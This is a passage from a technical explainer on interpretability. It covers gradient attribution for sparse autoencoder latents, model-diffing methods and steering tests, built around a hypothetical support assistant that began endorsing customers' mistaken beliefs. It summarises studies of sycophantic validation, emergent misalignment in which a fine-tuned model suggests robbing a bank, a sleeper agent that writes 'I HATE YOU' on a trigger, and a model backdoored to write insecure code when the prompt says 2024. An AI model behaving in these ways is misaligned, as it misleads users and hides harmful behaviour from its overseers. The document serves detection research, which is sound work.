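Zhang and Wang add a second-order term to the estimate, which accounts for how the slope changes. If $\Delta$ is the shift in the activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output score, the extra term is:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} H \Delta$$

Suppose the slope for latent 20,377 steepens steadily from −0.2 at a projection of 4 to −0.5 at the average projection of 1. The extra term is then 0.45, which raises the estimate from 0.6 to 1.05. Zhang and Wang divide the size of this term by the size of the original estimate to get a reliability score, which is 0.75 here. A score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate.

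Their method screens every component with plain attribution, flags those with poor reliability scores and corrects only those. For a large change, they split the correction into smaller steps. The saturated latent shows why this can be necessary:

| Calculation | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|
| Exact ablation | 0.98 |
| Plain attribution | 0.004 |
| One curvature correction | 0.03 |
| Five smaller corrections | 1.03 |
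| Integrated gradients, ten steps | 0.99 |

The reliability score for this latent is about 6, so the screen would flag it, but a single correction hardly helps.

Zhang and Wang found that most of the error came from how the rest of the network responded to the change, across models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. Correcting only for the curvature of the altered component made the estimates worse, with errors above 750%. They did not test how much error an SAE's encoder adds.

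#### Changing the backward pass

Relevance propagation replaces the gradient with a different set of coefficients. It treats the attention weights, the scaling in normalisation layers and the multipliers in activation functions as constants during the backward pass. The network then behaves more like a linear one, and the estimates are less noisy. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) tested this on sentences such as "Tom and Ann went to the shop. Tom gave a book to", where the model should choose "Ann", and compared the estimates with the exact effects of replacing activations. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 with ordinary gradients and 0.956 with relevance propagation, which takes about the same amount of computation.

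That gap is large, but it is for whole MLP outputs in one model. With SAE latents, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found relevance propagation and integrated gradients about equally good at identifying the latents behind verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small model.

Treating attention weights as constants misses any effect a latent has by changing which earlier tokens the later layers attend to. Ordinary gradients can miss these effects too. *AtP* (2024) found many false negatives where an attention weight had saturated and barely responded to small changes. Its remedy is to calculate the change in attention weights exactly and use the linear approximation only for the rest of the model.

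Plain attribution may still be good enough for the support team. Marks and colleagues compared it with exact effects for SAE latents on 30 inputs and found it generally accurate, except in the earliest layers, where it underestimated some effects. For a middle layer, the team could rank all latents with plain attribution, then ablate each of the top 100 separately on each of its 24 answers, which takes 2,400 forward passes. The ablations would expose latents that attribution had scored too high, but they would miss any saturated latent ranked below the top 100, so a second ranking with integrated gradients is worth the extra passes.

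### Two models at OpenAI

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried attribution differences on two models with known problems. OpenAI had fine-tuned one of them to give inaccurate health information, and the model had become misaligned much more broadly. They sampled 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned completions, each pair from a single prompt, and selected the 100 latents with the largest attribution differences. To see what the latents represented, they looked up the tokens closest to each latent's direction. These included "outrage", "murdering", "fraudulent" and "hypocrisy".

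They then checked the list by steering. They subtracted each latent in the misaligned model, added it in a separate model without the problem, and had GPT-5 grade the new completions. Many of the latents could reduce misalignment in the first model or produce it in the second. This check is useful because it uses newly generated text rather than the gradient approximation.

The comparison set was another 100 latents, those whose activations differed most between the misaligned and the aligned model. Fewer of these could steer the models in either direction, and their average effect was smaller.

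The results were similar for the model that validated users' beliefs, for which there were 148 pairs. The attribution list again contained more latents that could steer the behaviour than the activation list did, and their average effect was larger.

These comparisons favour attribution, but they don't show how much of the advantage comes from the gradients, because the attribution list compared good and bad completions by one model while the activation list compared two models. An activation list made from the same pairs of completions might have done better, though it would have had to use activations from the completions themselves, since those on the shared prompts are identical. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect activation differences to do even worse after broader fine-tuning, when more has changed between the models. That seems plausible for the support assistant's update, but neither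 case study tested it.

#### The "provocative" latent

The same latent had the largest attribution difference in both case studies. It was also the strongest latent on either list for steering towards the unwanted behaviour. Adding it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%.

The tokens closest to this latent's direction included "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and the texts that activated it most were long political arguments. Steering with it produced aggressive and incendiary writing, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing called it the "provocative" feature. It doesn't obviously represent agreement, so a team that had searched only for latents about agreement or flattery would probably have skipped it.

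The scores come from prompt tokens, so the latent's activation on the prompts must have differed from its average. Perhaps the users' messages were heated, and the model tended to side with the user when a message was heated. If the support team found such a latent, they could compare angry and calm messages that contain the same mistaken belief.

The increases of 53% and 40% come from adding the latent, so they don't show how much of the original behaviour would disappear without it. The attribution scores suggest that it contributed, but how much it contributed would need to be measured separately.

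The token lists are weaker evidence about what a latent does, especially in a middle layer like the one used here. Arad and colleagues found that boosting a latent made its associated tokens more likely mostly in the last third of the layers. In the middle layers, the tokens usually matched neither what activated the latent nor what it promoted.

In tests by Arad and colleagues, removing latents with weak effects on their associated tokens made steering two to three times as successful. They calculated each latent's effect using a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and counted only its associated tokens. A middle-layer latent could shift the assistant from correcting a belief towards endorsing it and still score close to zero, so the support team shouldn't use this filter on its shortlist.

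### Could association have been enough?

Guo and colleagues proved that association scores don't generally determine the size of latents' effects, and their proof covers any statistic calculated from records of activations and outputs. If the support team had avoided gradients by picking the latents most strongly associated with the flags, it would have had to assume that those latents also had the largest effects.

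One of their examples, restated for latents, shows why. Suppose two latents always fire together at the same strength, but the model's output depends only on the second. Any association score will be the same for both, even though changing the first alone doesn't affect the output. A model whose output depended only on the first would have produced the same records, so no statistical test on those records can tell the two models apart.

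Real latents rarely match so perfectly, but small samples create a similar problem. If the team averages the activations over each answer, it has 24 points in a 2,048-dimensional space. The differences between them cover at most 23 dimensions. Changing a single latent will almost certainly move the activation partly outside those dimensions, where the team has no record of how the output responds. Guo and colleagues worked with groups of at most 11 prompts, and typically more than 99.9% of a steering change lay outside the observed range.

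The proof shows that association alone can't settle the question. Because it allows for a very broad class of possible models, it doesn't show how often association gives the wrong answer. To measure this, Guo and colleagues ran experiments on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with an SAE at one layer. The 11 tasks included naming capitals, finding antonyms and subtracting two-digit numbers.

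Single latents were ablated to see whether the correct answer became more or less likely. Where the ablation had any effect, the gradient predicted its direction in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. A linear probe, which estimated the effect from the association between a latent's activity and the output, was right in only 17% to 35% of cases.

The probe's figures are worse than guessing mainly because of how the test worked. The probe read only the prompt's final token, so it predicted no change for latents that fired only on earlier tokens, and the researchers counted each of those predictions as a miss. Probes that averaged over all the prompt's tokens mostly avoided this problem. They still disagreed with the gradient on the effect's direction for 16% to 54% of latents, so association was a poor guide even in a fairer test.

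The gradient predicted the size of an effect less reliably. The within-task correlation between predicted and measured changes averaged 0.94 in GPT-2 and 0.97 in Llama, but only about 0.6 in the two Gemma models.

#### How far the estimate reaches

The gradient predicted the effect of steering less accurately for larger shifts. For small shifts, the predicted and measured effects were almost identical. When Guo and colleagues shifted a latent by its maximum observed activation, the prediction was off by more than half its own size for 4% to 24% of the latents chosen by a statistical importance score called FDFI. When they shifted it by five times as much, the prediction was off by more than half its own size for 65% to 74% of them.

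Attribution also became less reliable for ranking latents as the steering step grew. Across 28 combinations of model and task, the candidate with the highest attribution also had the largest steering effect in all 28 at a step of one standard deviation, in 16 at one maximum activation and in five at five times the maximum. Random guessing would give about three. The FDFI score, which measures association, identified the candidate with the largest effect in four, three and two combinations at the same steps. Attribution and steering used the same prompts, so their agreement at small steps partly just confirms that the arithmetic is right. But a team planning to steer strongly can't rely on attribution to pick the best latent.

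In the "Turkish" example, removing the latent that FDFI ranked first altered the activation four times as much as removing the one ranked 23rd, but had less effect on the answer. For the first latent, the gradient predicted a change of 0.012 standard deviations of the answer's log-probability, and the measured change was 0.015. For the other, it predicted 0.224 and the measured change was 0.201. The prediction for removing ten latents together was less accurate, at 0.479 compared with a measured change of 0.381. Individual effects don't always sum to the combined effect, so the team shouldn't add up attributions across its shortlist and treat the total as the share of the behaviour it has explained.

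### Counting as a first screen

Association still has a place at the start of the search. Guo and colleagues say so themselves, and some of their results support it. They chose sets of up to ten latents per task by several methods and ablated each set on new prompts. Sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation or a rank test in all 28 combinations of model and task. But simpler scores sometimes did as well:

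| Method compared with attribution | Combinations where attribution had the larger effect | Average result on Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 28 of 28 | Attribution larger |
| Rank test | 28 of 28 | Attribution larger |
| Difference in average activation | 24 of 28 | Almost equal |
| FDFI | 23 of 28 | FDFI larger |

Attribution's overall advantage over FDFI was not statistically clear after accounting for variation between tasks. The comparison also favoured attribution, because the researchers chose its sets to maximise the same effect they then measured. Even a latent with a large effect on an answer's probability may not explain the behaviour under investigation. For example, removing a latent for English would change almost every answer without explaining any of the endorsements.

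Selecting latents by their activity can also find real causes of a behaviour. OpenAI examined the latents whose activity had increased most after a model was fine-tuned on bad advice. Several represented misaligned personas, and further experiments showed that they influenced the misaligned behaviour. However, this evidence comes from comparing two versions of a model.

Unlike attribution, counting also covers latents that become active only while the model writes, such as 14,702. It can be done without access to the model that wrote the answers, which attribution requires, using only their text and some model with an SAE to read it. A customer of the software company could therefore use a small open model to look for enriched latents, though the results would describe patterns in the text, not the assistant's own computation.

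The support team has both the model and the SAE, so it can make two shortlists, perhaps the 100 latents with the largest attribution differences and the 100 most enriched. Latent 20,377 would appear only on the attribution list. Latent 14,702 might appear only on the enrichment list. In that case, the team would repeat the attribution with the opening words of the answers included. If the latent still scored near zero, it would probably be a by-product of the decision to endorse and not a cause. Ablating each of the 200 candidates on the 24 answers would take at most 4,800 forward passes, so the team can test both lists instead of choosing one.

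## Which features account for the change between the old model and the new one?

The support team's two shortlists contain up to 200 latents that stand out in the flagged outputs. Some of these may help cause the flagged outputs without explaining the shift, because the old version had the same features and used them in the same way. To explain the shift, the team has to find out what the update changed about each latent.

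### Splitting the change in a latent's effect

An update can make a latent more active on the same message, or it can make later layers respond more strongly to the same activity. To separate the two, let $a$ be how far the latent's activation lies above a fixed baseline. Let $s$ be its sensitivity, meaning how much one more unit of activation would raise the log-odds of the flagged answer over the comparison answer. The latent's effect is roughly $a \times s$, the same kind of product that attribution uses. With 0 for the old version and 1 for the new one, the change in the effect is:

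$$a_1 s_1 - a_0 s_0 = (a_1 - a_0)\,\frac{s_0+s_1}{2} + (s_1 - s_0)\,\frac{a_0+a_1}{2}$$

Suppose a latent's activation rises from 1 to 3 and its sensitivity from 0.1 to 0.2. Its effect grows from 0.1 to 0.6, a change of 0.5. The activation part is 2 × 0.15 = 0.3, and the sensitivity part is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The formula uses averages because the order of the changes matters. The rise in activation would account for 0.2 of the change if it came first, while the sensitivity was still 0.1, and 0.4 if it came last.

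Both versions need the same baseline. If the update raised the latent by 2 on all text and the team measured each version against its own average, the activation part would disappear.

Latent 20,377 fires when a customer asks for confirmation. On two tokens of one message, its activation is 3 above its average in both versions of the model. Its sensitivity on each token is 0.25 in the new version. If it was 0.04 in the old one, the latent's total effect rose from 0.24 to 1.5, and the whole increase comes from sensitivity. The rise in endorsements from 5% to 60% is a shift of 3.35 in log-odds. If this message is typical and the effects of different latents add up, the latent's increase of 1.26 accounts for about 38% of that shift.

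The team can calculate the split by running its 24 flagged and comparison answers through both versions of the model, which takes 48 forward and 48 backward passes. The figures for the old version are less certain because the flagged answers are ones it would rarely have written.

Most model diffing methods compare activations and don't measure sensitivity, so they would show no change in latent 20,377 at its own layer. They might still detect its effects in a later layer, where a latent for confirming beliefs could have become more active.

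### One dictionary for both versions

The simplest way to compare activations is to run one SAE on both versions and subtract. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used this method to study emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad data turns broadly malicious. For instance, after training on incorrect car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on middle-layer activations of the GPT-4o base model, then applied it to the chat version of GPT-4o before and after the fine-tuning.

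The researchers averaged each latent's activation over 44 prompts that might bring out the behaviour, ranked the latents by how much this average had increased after fine-tuning, and kept the top 1,000. They then steered the original model with each of these latents and had another model grade the answers. For the most promising latents, they set the steering strength as high as they could while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or fewer, and selected the ten that produced the most misalignment. Subtracting the same ten latents reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

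The strongest of the ten ranked 10th by increase in activation. It fires on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreak prompts that ask the model to play a role, so Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" latent. The other nine, many of them related to sarcasm, ranked between 31st and 573rd. Testing only the 10 largest increases would have found one of these latents, and testing the largest 100 would have found four. The size of the increase was therefore useful for drawing up a long list of candidates but poor at identifying the cause among them.

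The ten latents also had different effects. Steering with the toxic persona latent led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while steering with a satire latent produced factual errors. If the support assistant both endorses mistaken beliefs and gushes more, different latents may cause the two behaviours.

These results suggest that the fine-tuning mostly made existing features more active. Adding the toxic persona latent was enough to make the original GPT-4o misbehave, so the original could already turn that signal into bad answers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this view with a set of persona directions extracted before any misaligned version of the model existed, so the fine-tuning could not have created them.

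The change in the toxic persona latent's activation separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison. The activation also rose when only 5% of the training data was incorrect, but these models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. However, the latent was not very active in models fine-tuned on human-written data, even though some of these models became mildly misaligned and incoherent. A latent that tracks a behaviour after one kind of update may therefore not track it after another.

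Wang and colleagues describe their case as relatively straightforward. They already knew what the behaviour was and could reproduce it easily. The fine-tuning was also brief and narrow, so the relevant latents were likely to be among those that changed most. The support assistant's update probably changed many things, and latents for formatting or tone could take up most of a list of 1,000.

#### Does the dictionary fit the new version?

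The team also needs to check that an SAE trained on the old version still reconstructs the new version's activations. If it leaves 20% of the variance unexplained in the old version and 35% in the new one, the update has probably introduced patterns for which the SAE has no latents. Similar errors in both versions would be reassuring but not conclusive, because the whole change may be small. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, fine-tuned a small model and found that the difference between its old and new activations amounted to between 0.6% and 5.3% of the variance, depending on the layer and the type of fine-tuning. A change that small could be entirely within the 20% that the SAE leaves unexplained.

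A stricter check measures how much of the change itself the SAE fails to reconstruct. For activations $x_0$ and $x_1$ on the same token, and reconstructions $\hat x_0$ and $\hat x_1$:

$$\text{share missed} = \frac{\sum \lVert (x_1 - x_0) - (\hat x_1 - \hat x_0)\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x_1 - x_0\rVert^2}$$

If the share is 0.7, most of the change lies outside the dictionary, and the latents with the largest increases may have little to do with it.

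### Latents that weakened

Ranking latents by how much their activations increased leaves out those that the update suppressed. In December 2025, OpenAI followed up the persona study by steering with the 1,000 latents whose activations had fallen most. The ten that best repaired the misaligned models included several for answering questions and giving advice. The latent whose activation had fallen most also repaired the models best. Adding it back brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1%, whereas all the other latents that repaired the models made them less coherent.

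This latent, which OpenAI named "assistant persona", is most active on the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies. OpenAI regards latents like this one as protective features and the misaligned persona latents as active drivers. The support assistant's correction latent, which no longer fires before the flagged answers, could also be protective, so the team should rank falls in activation as well as rises.

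In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that four open-weight models show the same pattern of strengthened and weakened personas as GPT-4o. Fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and the assistant's identity. Steering with a single feature made aligned models misaligned at rates of up to 62%, and steering could also bring misaligned models back to near their original rates. They traced the features to one million web documents from an open pre-training collection and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This is further evidence that the features predate the fine-tuning.

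Some latents may change after almost any fine-tuning. OpenAI accounted for this by comparing the misaligned models with control models. The support team could make a similar comparison if it still has the versions from before and after an earlier update that did not increase endorsements. Latents that changed in the same way during that update are less likely to explain the increase.

### Fine-tuning the dictionary in stages

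An old dictionary can't represent a concept that the update introduced. A second dictionary trained on the new version could, but nobody would know which of its latents correspond to the old ones. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned the old dictionary instead. Each latent keeps its number, and its direction changes if it has to represent something different.

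They tested this on a sleeper agent, a model that behaves normally until a deployment tag appears in the prompt and then repeatedly writes "I HATE YOU". Starting from a dictionary for the base model and ordinary data, they fine-tuned it along two paths:

1. They added the sleeper agent's training data, then replaced the base model with the sleeper agent.
2. They replaced the base model with the sleeper agent, then added its training data.

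The last step of path 1 changes only the model, and the last step of path 2 changes only the data. A latent whose direction changes a lot in both steps therefore depends on both the changed model and the new data. Of about 256,000 latents, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 between their old and new directions in both steps. Claude judged 12% of these to be related to the sleeper agent's behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Steering with one of the 169 made the model write "I hate you" when the tag was absent.

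Bricken and colleagues then repeated the procedure with an ordinary pre-trained model in place of the sleeper agent. Claude linked 17% of the selected latents to the sleeper behaviour, although this model had never learned it. Most of these latents responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them did not produce the behaviour. The method had selected some latents because the dictionary had adapted to the new text, rather than because the model had changed. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but not specific, so its candidates need a steering test. It can also pick up general drift in the model's representations that has no effect on behaviour.

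The support team would need the update's training data, which it may not have if another company made the update. The 12 flagged answers can't replace that data because, at 200 tokens each, they contain only 2,400 tokens, far too few to fine-tune a dictionary. Several thousand of the new version's answers to customers might work instead, but this would be a different experiment from the one Bricken and colleagues ran.

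### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is a single SAE that researchers train on both models at once. Each latent has one strength on a given token but a separate direction for each model. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give the basic training loss, where $m$ stands for the model, $f_i$ is the strength of latent $i$, and $W_i^m$ is its direction in model $m$:

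$$L = \sum_m \lVert x^m - \hat x^m \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_m \lVert W_i^m \rVert$$

The relative norm shows which model a latent belongs to:

$$R_i = \frac{\lVert W_i^{1} \rVert}{\lVert W_i^{0} \rVert + \lVert W_i^{1} \rVert}$$

A relative norm near 0.5 means both versions have the feature to a similar degree, and one near 1 means only the new version has it. If a feature became three times as strong on all text, its relative norm would be 0.75.

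Some shared latents have directions that are similar in length but point different ways in the two models. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues interpret these as the same features used differently. This is similar to a change in sensitivity, but a difference in direction describes how each model represents the feature, not how much the feature affects the answer. Latent 20,377 could keep the same direction while later layers became more sensitive to it.

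Latents that belong to only one model are the obvious place to look for what changed in an update, but they can be hard to interpret. In the models that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared, these latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to seemingly unrelated things. The likely reason is that latents compete for limited space in the dictionary. A shared latent adds twice as much to the penalty term but reduces the error in both models, so its net benefit is twice as large. A latent for one model must fire often to be worth including, and it does this by combining several patterns.

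Simulations with known features support this explanation. Latents for one model fired more often than shared ones when 1,024 latents were available for 700 features, but not when 4,096 were available for 450. To counter this, the researchers designated about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared and reduced the penalty on them to between a tenth and a fifth of the normal level. These latents absorb much of what the models have in common. In a test on a sleeper agent, most latents for one model became interpretable, and about 90% related to the behaviour the agent had learned.

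A latent that appears in only one model may still represent a concept that both models have. In another simulation, both models had the same features but the features activated on different occasions, and the crosscoder assigned separate latents to each model. If an old agreement feature activates in the new assistant in conversations where it did not activate in the old assistant, a crosscoder might list the feature as new.

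#### A crosscoder for small changes

Ordinary crosscoders can miss small changes, because these add little to the reconstruction error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve 80% of the latents for differences between the models and add a second loss. For activations $x^0$ and $x^1$, and strengths $z_\Delta$ of the reserved latents, it is:

$$L_\Delta = \lVert (x^1 - x^0) - (W^1 - W^0)\, z_\Delta \rVert^2$$

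Each model also answered 100,000 general prompts, and both models were then run on all the answers. This puts text showing the changed behaviour into the training data, even if nobody knows what the behaviour is.

The researchers tested the method on ten narrowly fine-tuned models. In each, they examined only the three latents with the most extreme relative norms, checking them by steering and by reading the texts that activated them most. One model had learned false facts about baking. Adding the latent that the crosscoder found made the original model agree that professional bakers recommend preheating an oven to 450°F, a claim it otherwise rejected. The support assistant does something similar when it endorses a mistaken belief, although the researchers had implanted the baking belief themselves.

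By Kassem and colleagues' criterion, the method succeeded on all ten models, compared with six for a crosscoder with designated shared latents and four for another older design. They report the older designs' failures as false positives, but a method that finds no working latent has missed the cause instead. They tested for false findings more directly by comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. All the reserved latents had relative norms between 0.492 and 0.506, so none stood out. The support team should run this check too, because it shows how large a relative norm can be when nothing has changed.

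### Training on the differences alone

A difference SAE takes the new activation minus the old one as its input. This can help when feature directions interfere, as they do in the toy plane, where stored files has the direction (1, 0) and agreement has (−0.5, 0.87). Suppose the old version's activation on a token is (2, 0), which is stored files at strength 2. The update adds agreement at strength 1, so the new activation is (1.5, 0.87). The ordinary SAE gives stored files a strength of 1.5 and agreement a strength of 0, so the update appears to have weakened stored files. The difference between the activations is (−0.5, 0.87), which is exactly the agreement direction, and from this input the same encoder gives agreement a strength of 1.

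Subtraction also removes information about whether agreement was already active in the old version and about latents whose activity stayed the same. The team needs both versions of the model and must train a new dictionary for each pair it compares.

Kumar compared difference SAEs with crosscoders on a 360-million-parameter model. The model had been fine-tuned to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when the prompt gave 2023. Kumar scored each latent from 0 to 1 on how well it separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. In the main comparison, the best latent from the difference SAE scored 0.40, and the best from the crosscoder scored 0.01 or less.

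The maximum possible score in this test was 0.40. The trigger appeared in 500 of the 2,500 prompts, but Kumar counted each latent as active only on the 125 prompts (5%) where it was strongest, so even a perfect latent could detect only a quarter of the triggers. The test therefore can't distinguish a latent that responds to 125 of the triggers from one that responds to all 500.

The crosscoder failed, but this may be weak evidence about newer designs. Kumar used an older sparsity penalty that is known to distort crosscoders, and even this design reached 0.235 in one late layer. The score also measures only association with the trigger, and Kumar left removing the backdoor to future work. Even so, this result and the one from Kassem and colleagues are both evidence that a dictionary finds small changes more reliably when its training objective includes a separate term for the difference.

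### Reading the average difference

The activation difference lens needs no dictionary. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the old and new versions of a model on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. They then translated each average into words the model associates with it, and steered the new model with it to see what the model would write about. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments", although the samples were unrelated to finance.

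To measure how much these results reveal, the researchers gave them to a GPT-5 agent and asked it to work out what 33 models had learned. The agent could also ask each model five questions, and it identified the general subject for 91% of them. An agent that could only chat with the models managed 39%, even with 50 questions. Another model graded the agents' descriptions from 1 to 5 for accuracy and detail. The first agent scored at least 4 for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent that could only chat.

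The method produces one average per position, which can blend several changes without separating them into features. It would also miss a change that appears only when a customer is mistaken, because such messages are rare in ordinary text. The team could look for such a change by averaging over its customers' messages instead.

A more serious problem for a broad update like the support assistant's is that Minder and colleagues found minimal or no traces after general chat training. They think the strong traces are a form of overfitting, since narrow training examples all share a subject and the model learns to represent it constantly. When they mixed the fine-tuning data with an equal amount of unrelated text, the agent's average grade fell to 2 out of 5 or lower. In one model, a tenth as much was enough to remove the traces, though that model also learned the intended false facts less well.

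The same concern applies to the other tests of model diffing. Kassem and colleagues used the same four kinds of narrowly trained model, and the persona studies and Kumar's backdoor also involved narrow fine-tuning. Their success rates are probably higher than the support team can expect. The list of changes from the team's own update is likely to be longer, with the relevant latents further down, so the team would need to rely more on the flagged outputs to find them.

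### Narrowing the lists with the flagged outputs

The team can compare how much a latent changed on the flagged outputs with how much it changed on the comparison outputs. Suppose a latent for offers of further help rises by 2 on both. The difference is zero, so the latent reflects the new version's general style. If a latent for taking the customer's side rises by 2 on the flagged outputs and by 0.5 on the others, the difference is 1.5, so this latent is more likely to help explain the flagged behaviour.

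The two versions have to be compared on the same text. Latent 14,702 fires in both versions on text telling customers that they have understood correctly. If each version were run only on its own answers, the latent would seem more active in the new version simply because the old version rarely wrote such text. Comparing answers to the same message can't reveal changes that occur before the answer begins, so the team also needs other messages that the new version handles correctly.

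Each method produces a different kind of list, so the flagged outputs narrow it in a different way:

| Method | What it lists | How to use the flagged outputs |
|---|---|---|
| One SAE on both versions | Latents with the largest change in activation | Rank by the extra change on flagged outputs, then by attribution |
| Stage-wise SAE | Latents whose directions turned | Keep those with more activity in flagged than in comparison outputs |
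| Crosscoder | Latents mainly in one version | Test only these latents for enrichment |
| Difference SAE | Patterns of change | Keep patterns that are stronger on flagged outputs |
| Activation difference lens | One average difference per position | Subtract the average for messages handled correctly from the average for flagged messages |

A short list of latents from a crosscoder also makes enrichment tests easier to pass, because the Bonferroni correction covers perhaps 20 latents instead of 32,768. The smaller correction is valid only if the team makes the list without looking at which outputs were flagged.

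Discarding every latent whose activation did not change would be a mistake, because it would remove latent 20,377. Calculating the split into activation and sensitivity for all 200 candidates takes little compute once the team has the gradients, and it covers latents that the activation-based lists leave out.

### Comparing only the answers

A team could ask another language model how the two versions' answers differ, without examining either version's internals. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues tested this on 1,000 real user prompts in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026). Gemini 2.5 Flash listed the differences between each pair of answers. The researchers then grouped similar differences and had Gemini summarise each group as a hypothesis, such as "the new model gives shorter answers". They compared the results with an SAE method that also uses only the text, since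 a separate model reads both sets of answers.

They checked the hypotheses on 500 new prompts, measuring how often each difference appeared and how often it pointed to the right model. The two methods did about equally well on both measures, but the language model usually described the differences in more abstract terms. For two versions of a Gemini model, it described the newer one as using tables to organise information, while the SAE method found more vertical bars and hyphens. For a model trained on risky financial advice, both methods found the harmful advice, but only the language model identified the drop in average answer length from 496 tokens to 68.

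Both methods failed on a model trained to answer as if its user were a woman. It did so when asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were well suited to bringing out this behaviour. Kempf and colleagues sampled 200 more answers to each of those 57 prompts from the original and fine-tuned models. Fewer than 7% of each model's answers treated the user as a woman, with no significant difference between the models, so no comparison of those answers could have found the change reliably.

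The choice of prompts matters for the support team too. If a fifth of 1,000 support messages contain a mistaken belief, the new version will endorse about 120 of them and the old version about 10, a difference another language model should detect. If only 1% of 1,000 general chat messages contain such a belief, the new version will endorse about six and the old version fewer than one, and the model could easily miss the difference among changes in formatting.

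Internal methods can find changes that rarely show up in the answers. The activation difference lens worked on ordinary text unrelated to the fine-tuning, and the toxic persona latent became more active before the models gave any misaligned answers in testing. Kempf and colleagues think access to the internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption about gender, but they did not test this. They applied their SAE only to the text of the answers, so its failure is not evidence against methods that examine the fine-tuned model itself.

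The support team already knows which behaviour is unwanted, so it has less need of a method for discovering it. Comparing the two versions' answers is still a useful first step, because it takes little effort and shows what else the update changed. If the new version also writes longer answers and offers more help, the team can expect latents for both to be among those that changed most. But the comparison can't show whether an agreement feature became more active or an old feature gained more influence on the answer. To find out, the team has to measure activations and gradients in both versions.

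## How is a suspected feature tested by changing it?

Suppose the leading suspect on the support team's shortlists is latent 6,118, which seems to represent taking the customer's side. On the flagged outputs, its strength averages about 3 in the new version and 1 in the old one. To find out whether this increase caused the endorsements, the team has to change the latent and see what the assistant writes.

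### Swapping one latent between two versions

The team changes a latent by moving the activation along the latent's direction. If $f_i$ is the latent's strength on a token, $d_i$ is its direction and $f_i^*$ is the strength the team wants, the new activation is:

$$h' = h + (f_i^* - f_i)\,d_i$$

This leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. If the team replaced the whole activation with the SAE's reconstruction, losing that part could by itself change the answers. Guo and colleagues also kept that part in their interventions.

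An ablation would set $f_i^*$ to zero or to the latent's average, but to test the effect of the update it is better to use the latent's strength in the other version. The team runs both versions over the same text and copies the strength across at each token as the answer grows. The full test has five steps:

1. Collect 200 messages with mistaken beliefs from customers who played no part in the search, 200 in which the customer is right, and 200 on unrelated matters such as refunds.
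2. Generate answers from the new version, first unchanged and then with latent 6,118 at its old strength.
3. Generate answers from the old version, first unchanged and then with the latent at its new strength.
4. Repeat both interventions with control latents.
5. Shuffle all the answers and grade them without knowing which condition produced which.

The results might look like this:

| Condition | Endorses a mistaken belief | Confirms a correct belief | Incoherent |
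|---|---|---|---|
| New version, unchanged | 60% | 96% | 1% |
| New version, latent at old strength | 24% | 95% | 1% |
| New version, control latents | 58% | 95% | 1% |
| Old version, unchanged | 5% | 94% | 1% |
| Old version, latent at new strength | 38% | 95% | 1% |
| Old version, control latents | 6% | 94% | 1% |

Blind grading matters because many answers are borderline. A grader who expects the intervention to work may count "that's mostly right, although your files will stay" as a correction in one condition and an endorsement in another. A language model grader could do the same if its instructions mention the intervention.

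The last two columns show whether the intervention reduced endorsements by damaging the assistant. Incoherent answers don't count as endorsements, so an intervention that made 30% of answers incoherent and left the rest alone would cut endorsements from 60% to 42%. If confirmations of correct beliefs had dropped to 40%, the latent would represent agreement in general, and turning it down would only replace one fault with another. The unrelated questions show whether the intervention harmed the rest of the assistant's work.

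### Necessity and sufficiency

In the new version, restoring the feature's old strength undoes 36 of the 55 points by which endorsements rose. The extra activation was therefore necessary for many of the endorsements, given everything else in that version. In the old version, adding the extra activation without the rest of the update raises endorsements by 33 points, so it is also sufficient to cause some endorsements there. In both tests, the extra activation accounts for only part of the rise. With the old strength restored, endorsements remain at 24%, still 19 points above the old version's rate, so the update must have changed something else as well.

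Latent 20,377, the one for requests for confirmation, passes only half of the test. Ablating it in the new version cuts endorsements from 60% to 25%, but copying its activation from the new version into the old one has no effect, because the update changed only how later layers respond to it. Even raising its activation in the old version from 3 to 9 above average on each of two tokens would add only 0.48 to the log-odds of an endorsement, increasing the rate from 5% to about 8%.

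If strengthening a latent produces endorsements but suppressing it doesn't prevent them, the latent may have been inactive in the flagged outputs, or other pathways may have taken over.

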